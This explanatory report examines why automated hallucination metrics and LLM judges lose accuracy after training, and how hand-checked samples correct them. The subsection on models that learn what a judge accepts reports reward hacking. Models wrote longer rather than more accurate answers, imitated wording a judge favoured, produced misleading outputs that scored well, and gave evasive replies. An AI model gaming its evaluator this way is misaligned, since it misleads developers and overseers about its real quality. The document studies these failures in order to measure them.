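The human error counts for images may depend on how people checked the answers. People marked each false segment in RLHF-V's answers, but gave only one verdict per answer for the RLAIF-V models. If people miss more errors when they give a single verdict, the human error rates for RLAIF-V are too low both before and after training. The measured improvement could then be too large or too small, depending on whether the errors left after training are easier or harder to overlook.

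## Why can a metric become less accurate after training, and can a hand-checked sample correct it?

As the made-up example of the 100 captions showed, a metric's sensitivity can fall after training even though the metric itself hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026), a study of language-model judges in deployed chatbots, calls this kind of change "judge drift", in which a fixed judge agrees less with people because the text it evaluates has changed.

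### How sensitivity falls

Training removes the errors that its feedback can identify. If the metric detects the same errors, most of those left are ones it misses, so its sensitivity falls. In the invented example below, a metric whose specificity stays at 95% scores 400 answers from a model before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 300 (75%) | 220 (55%) |
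| Of these, flagged by the metric | 195 (sensitivity 65%) | 44 (sensitivity 20%) |
| Of these, missed by the metric | 105 | 176 |
| Clean answers flagged by mistake | 5 of 100 | 9 of 180 |
| Reported rate | 200 ÷ 400 = 50% | 53 ÷ 400 = 13% |

The metric misses more flawed answers after training (176) than before (105), even if training added no new errors. Suppose an answer mentions a dog that isn't there and also miscounts the people. The metric flags it because of the dog. If training removes the mention of the dog but not the miscount, the answer is still wrong, but the metric passes it.

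The example's numbers deliberately resemble RLHF-V's, whose Object HalBench rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2% while the human rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The resemblance doesn't prove that the same thing happened. Some of it can be checked with algebra, though. The reported rate combines the flawed answers that the metric catches with the clean ones that it flags by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

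which is the same as

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

The quantity in the first bracket is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags flawed and clean answers equally often. If sensitivity and specificity don't change, the last term stays constant, so the reported rate can't fall by a larger percentage than the true rate. With a fixed sensitivity of 65%, the metric's reported rate in the example would have been 38% after training, a fall of 24%, compared with a true fall of 27%.

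For RLHF-V and both RLAIF-V models, the percentage fall on Object HalBench was more than twice the human one. A metric with constant error rates couldn't produce this gap on the same answers. The prompts differed, but on the 50 descriptions written for Object HalBench's own prompts, RLHF-V's human rate fell only from 86% to 62%. This is enough to put limits on the metric's sensitivity, assuming that the 50 descriptions are typical:

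- **After training**, the metric flagged 12.2% of descriptions. Even if every flag was right, it caught at most 12.2 ÷ 62 = 20% of the flawed ones.
- **Before training**, it flagged 50.5%. Even if it wrongly flagged every clean description, it caught at least (50.5 − 14) ÷ 86 = 42% of the flawed ones.

The metric's sensitivity therefore seems to have at least halved (computed). Moving both human rates two standard errors in the least favourable direction changes the limits to 25% and 35%, so sensitivity still drops.

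The reason for the drop is less clear. RLHF-V's feedback came from people who corrected every kind of error, so it wasn't limited to a list of objects. By human count, object errors also fell less than position and number errors, the opposite of what we would expect if errors had simply shifted from objects to other types. If the mechanism is at work here, it probably operates within object errors. Training may have removed false mentions of COCO's everyday categories faster than those of less common things, such as the teapot in the earlier caption.

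RLAIF-V is a more natural candidate because a vision-language model supplied its labels. Such models, when used as judges, tend to miss more wrong relations than wrong objects. Training on their feedback therefore probably leaves more relation errors in place, and an object metric can't detect those either. But nobody has published human counts of each error type for the RLAIF-V models.

### A detector that was right about the ranking

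Gunjal and colleagues provide a more direct test. They had both people and their M-HalDetect detector score twelve sets of outputs from InstructBLIP, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. Some sets came from untrained models, some from versions trained with their DPO variant, and some consisted of outputs that the detector had picked as the best or worst of many. The detector's ranking of the twelve sets and the human ranking have a rank correlation of 0.93 (computed).

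That match is close partly because the sets vary widely in quality, with people judging 13% of the descriptive text false in the best set and 52% in the worst. Comparisons between particular sets are less reassuring. A lower detector score is better, and the last column is the human count.

| Outputs | Detector score | False text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no selection | 0.383 | 19.5% |
| LLaVA, best of 16 | 0.159 | 16.6% |
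| InstructBLIP, no training | 0.97 | 29% |
| InstructBLIP, trained to avoid errors and analysis | 0.85 | 30% |
| mPLUG-Owl, best of 16 | 0.595 | 29.3% |

When the detector selected LLaVA's outputs, the detector's raw score fell by 58%, while false text fell by 15%, as reported earlier. Training InstructBLIP to avoid subjective analysis as well as errors improved the detector's score by 12% but didn't reduce false text. In the last row, people found as much false text in mPLUG-Owl's selected outputs as in InstructBLIP's ordinary ones, but the detector scored them 0.595 and 0.97. A single conversion from detector score to true rate would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. With only 50 images, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

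The paper's abstract says that selection reduced mPLUG-Owl's hallucinations by 57%, but the human scores in the results table show the 44% reduction reported earlier. The detector's score fell by 53%, so it doesn't explain the 57% either.

Gunjal and colleagues noticed early on that one version of their detector, which sorted sentences into only two classes, gave very high scores to subjective analysis. Picking outputs by that score would have favoured captions with more commentary and less description, so they switched to a version with a separate class for analysis. They regard the detector as a cheap way to choose training settings early on, but not as a replacement for human annotation.

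### Models that learn what a judge accepts

A judge's errors can do more damage when its scores are used for training. Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had learned from human choices to score answers. The reward model picked the better of two held-out answers 65% of the time, close to the 69% rate at which people agreed with each other. But it sometimes missed hallucinations in LLaVA's answers, and LLaVA learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

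To correct this, they gave the reward model written facts about each image, such as five human captions. The table compares both versions with the same 7B model before reinforcement learning. LLaVA-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, tests helpfulness and reasoning.

| Version | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Reward model without the facts | 93.4 | 1.8 |
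| Reward model with the facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A developer who looked only at LLaVA-Bench would have seen a seven-point gain from a method that did not improve the hallucination rating. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a similar result with text. A system that revised its answers on the advice of a judge that had no access to the source material got worse at both instruction following and question answering. In instruction following, the loss grew with each round of revision.

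Training against a judge can also uncover unknown weaknesses in the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case where automatic optimisation raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording that the judge favoured. Testing on a separate benchmark doesn't always reveal this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges learned to write misleading outputs that also scored well on common benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

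A judge's accuracy can fall even when nobody has trained against it. The best measurements of this come from coding agents, because running a project's tests shows whether a patch works. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge patches by 35 agents for 250 real software issues. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from more capable agents more often than those from weaker agents. A follow-up with eight agents built on different software found the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failures.

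A better agent's failures are presumably harder to recognise, just as checkers found errors hardest to spot in captions by the strongest models. This matters for the RLHF-V puzzle because sensitivity can then fall even if the feedback and the metric don't overlap. However, Li's results are observational and concern code, not images.

### Saying less

Hand marking doesn't count omissions, so a model can lower both its human and automated hallucination scores by making fewer or vaguer claims. Both measures may then show an improvement that came partly from leaving things out.

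After fine-tuning on GPT-4V's descriptions, RLHF-V named 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. By the Poisson conversion used earlier, that is a rise from 0.25 to 0.60 object errors per answer. If the error rate per object had stayed the same, the extra objects would have raised the share only to about 36%. The extra detail therefore accounts for a little over half of the increase, and the rest comes from more frequent errors per object (computed).

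Much of RLHF-V's good score therefore depended on its modest level of detail. RLHF-V's developers attribute GPT-4V's richer detail partly to its processing images at a much higher resolution.

InstructBLIP is another example of length affecting the error rate. Its descriptions often end with a sentence of subjective analysis. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that training the model to avoid analysis made its descriptions longer, because it no longer had its usual way of finishing and ran out of accurate things to describe. At a more random output setting, false text in this version reached 42%, compared with 25% in the version whose training ignored analysis. They also saw signs that successful training had made descriptions slightly more generic and less precise. Their word-level rate leaves out analysis, so replacing description with commentary doesn't raise it.

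Sun and colleagues give an example of the kind of evasive answer that can score well on MMHal-Bench. The models were asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a picture where nobody is riding it. Two versions of LLaVA guessed. The preference-trained version replied that the image doesn't provide enough information, that the motorcycle is parked, and that the rider could be a man or a woman. It avoided guessing but never said that there was no rider.

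In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured vagueness in detailed captions directly. They broke human-written descriptions of 198 images into single claims. A language model then marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in a model's caption, and quoted the relevant words. A sentence that neither supported nor contradicted any claim counted as generic. Hu and colleagues compared the four quarters of each caption for six captioning models.

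Contradictions peaked in the middle of captions, where models add fine detail. Generic sentences, which are filler or give detail that the reference doesn't mention, rose on average from 10% of the first quarter of a caption to 28% of the last. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, they rose from 14% to 52%, while contradictions fell from 36% to 34%. A metric that counts only hallucinations would therefore rate the end of LLaVA-1.5's captions slightly better than the beginning, although about half of the end is generic.

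The training results show the same trade-off. Hu and colleagues compared four versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-4B. One had ordinary fine-tuning on a collection of captions. Another was trained with CapRL, a 2025 reinforcement learning method that rewards captions that can be used to answer questions about the image. A third was trained with PAGER, their own method, which rewards supported claims, gives extra credit for fine detail in the middle of the caption, and penalises contradictions, generic endings and excess length. The first two columns describe the last quarter of the caption. Length and facts are averages on IIW-400, one of their two image collections, and the last column is length multiplied by the published density of facts.

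| Version | Contradicted | Generic | Length (tokens) | Facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.8% | 41.2% | 257 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned on captions | 26.7% | 43.7% | 131 | 8 |
| CapRL | 28.3% | 32.2% | 475 | 15 |
| PAGER | 23.5% | 32.9% | 412 | 14 |

Fine-tuning reduced contradictions at the end of the caption, but it also halved the caption's length and removed about six of the 14 facts. PAGER reduced contradictions further and kept about as many facts as the original model, though its captions were 60% longer than the original's.

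Rewarding more content causes other problems. A reward for coverage alone led the model to repeat or reword important details, so PAGER also limits length. When Hu and colleagues replaced their separate rewards for the middle and the end with a single reward that grew towards the end, generic sentences fell slightly, to 30.7%, but contradictions rose to 29.1%, as the model replaced filler with invented detail.

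Hu and colleagues also had two volunteers check some of the verdicts against the images. Of 150 sentences marked as contradicted, 139 did conflict with the picture. The volunteers then examined about 100 generic sentences from the ends of the original model's captions and about 100 from PAGER's. They found false details in 4% of the original model's sentences and 5% of PAGER's. Hand checks of text that an automated method didn't flag, both before and after training, are rare. This one shows no sign that errors in such text became more common after training, but the sample is so small that the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 7. The check also didn't cover sentences that the method had marked as supported.

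### Correcting a score with hand-checked answers

If people check some of the answers, their verdicts can correct the metric's score. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a hand-labelled calibration set. For the trained model in the invented example, it gives

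(0.1325 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0825 ÷ 0.15 = 55%

which is correct. But a developer who had checked only the base model would use its sensitivity of 65% and get

(0.1325 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0825 ÷ 0.60 = 14%

The correction barely changes the reported 13%, so the developer would conclude that training cut hallucinations from 75% to 14%. Li derives a general expression for this error. When specificity is constant, the error equals the change in sensitivity times the true rate, divided by the old value of J. Here that is −0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or −41 percentage points. Because the expression divides by J, the error is larger when the judge is weaker.

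Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of flawed answers differs between the calibration set and the test set. Their proof assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. Preference training may break this assumption.

Two studies have measured what happens when a correction wrongly assumes that a metric's error rates are the same for two models. In Li's comparisons of successive coding agents, applying the old version's error rates to the new one raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase is noise, because dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but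 one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

Sharing one correction between models isn't safe just because a preliminary check finds no difference between them. On mathematics questions, Fiedler couldn't distinguish the judge's J for one model from its J for the other, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still produced a clear gap of 9 points between them. So each model, including the trained one, needs its own hand check.

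Another option is to improve the judge itself. *PromptOps* reports that repeatedly re-tuning a judge's prompt can restore its performance after drift, though the results depend on the judge and the tuning method. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, however, the tuning process fitted the ten cases it used and didn't carry over to human judgment in general. Even a re-tuned judge needs another hand check to show that it works on the new model's answers.

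### Prediction-powered inference

Once people have checked a random sample of the trained model's answers, there is a simpler way to use their verdicts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the metric's rate on all the answers and adds the average gap between people and the metric on the checked ones:

estimated rate = metric's rate on all answers + (human rate on the sample − metric's rate on the sample)

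Suppose people check 150 of the trained model's answers and find 80 flawed (53.3%), while the metric flags 17 of the 150 (11.3%), a gap of 42 points. If the metric reports 13.25% over thousands of answers, adding the gap gives an estimate of about 55%. This method doesn't require estimating the metric's sensitivity or specificity, but the sample has to come from the model under test. Using the base model's gap of 25 points (75% − 50%) would give an estimate of only 38%.

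A refinement called PPI++ changes how much the metric counts:

estimated rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (metric's rate on all answers − metric's rate on the sample)

The second term corrects for chance differences between the sample and the full set of answers. If the metric flags a smaller share of answers in the sample than overall, the sample probably has slightly fewer hallucinations than average, so the term raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the metric matches human judgments. For a useless metric, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human count. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI.

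*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically and in simulations. They proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes/no verdicts without further assumptions. The table shows 95% margins of error for the invented example, in percentage points, computed with their variance formulas for the case where people check 150 answers and the metric scores an unlimited number.

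| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human count alone | ±6.9 | ±8.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±11.4 | ±35.3 |
| PPI | ±7.4 | ±8.6 |
| PPI++ | ±5.9 | ±7.8 |

With PPI++, the 150 checked answers are as informative as about 205 before training, but only about 158 after it, when the metric catches only a fifth of the flawed answers. The drop in sensitivity that makes the correction necessary also leaves the metric with little to add to it. The Rogan–Gladen formula does far worse than using the checked answers alone, because it divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is only 0.15.

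The metric helps even less when comparing two versions of a model. Li simulated audits in which people label both versions' work on the same tasks and found that PPI narrowed the interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks. Successive versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a judge can help measure little difference between them. Li still recommends these paired audits because they remove the bias in judge-only comparisons.

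PPI can also give inaccurate estimates. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler advises publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J between models, and weakening the claim when these look bad.

Researchers increasingly use the method with model judges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that apply it to AI evaluation, and extends it to rankings in which earlier human votes determine which models to compare next. Most of the eight papers instead assume that researchers choose which answers to check without looking at earlier results.

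The published results for RLHF-V and RLAIF-V can't be combined this way, because PPI needs the metric's label and a person's label for the same answers, and those papers give only separate totals for Object HalBench and MHumanEval. Both corrections also assume the human labels are correct. If people overlook more errors after training, as they did when Pang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision to answer questions correctly, the corrected rate will be too low by the same amount as the rate from human checks.
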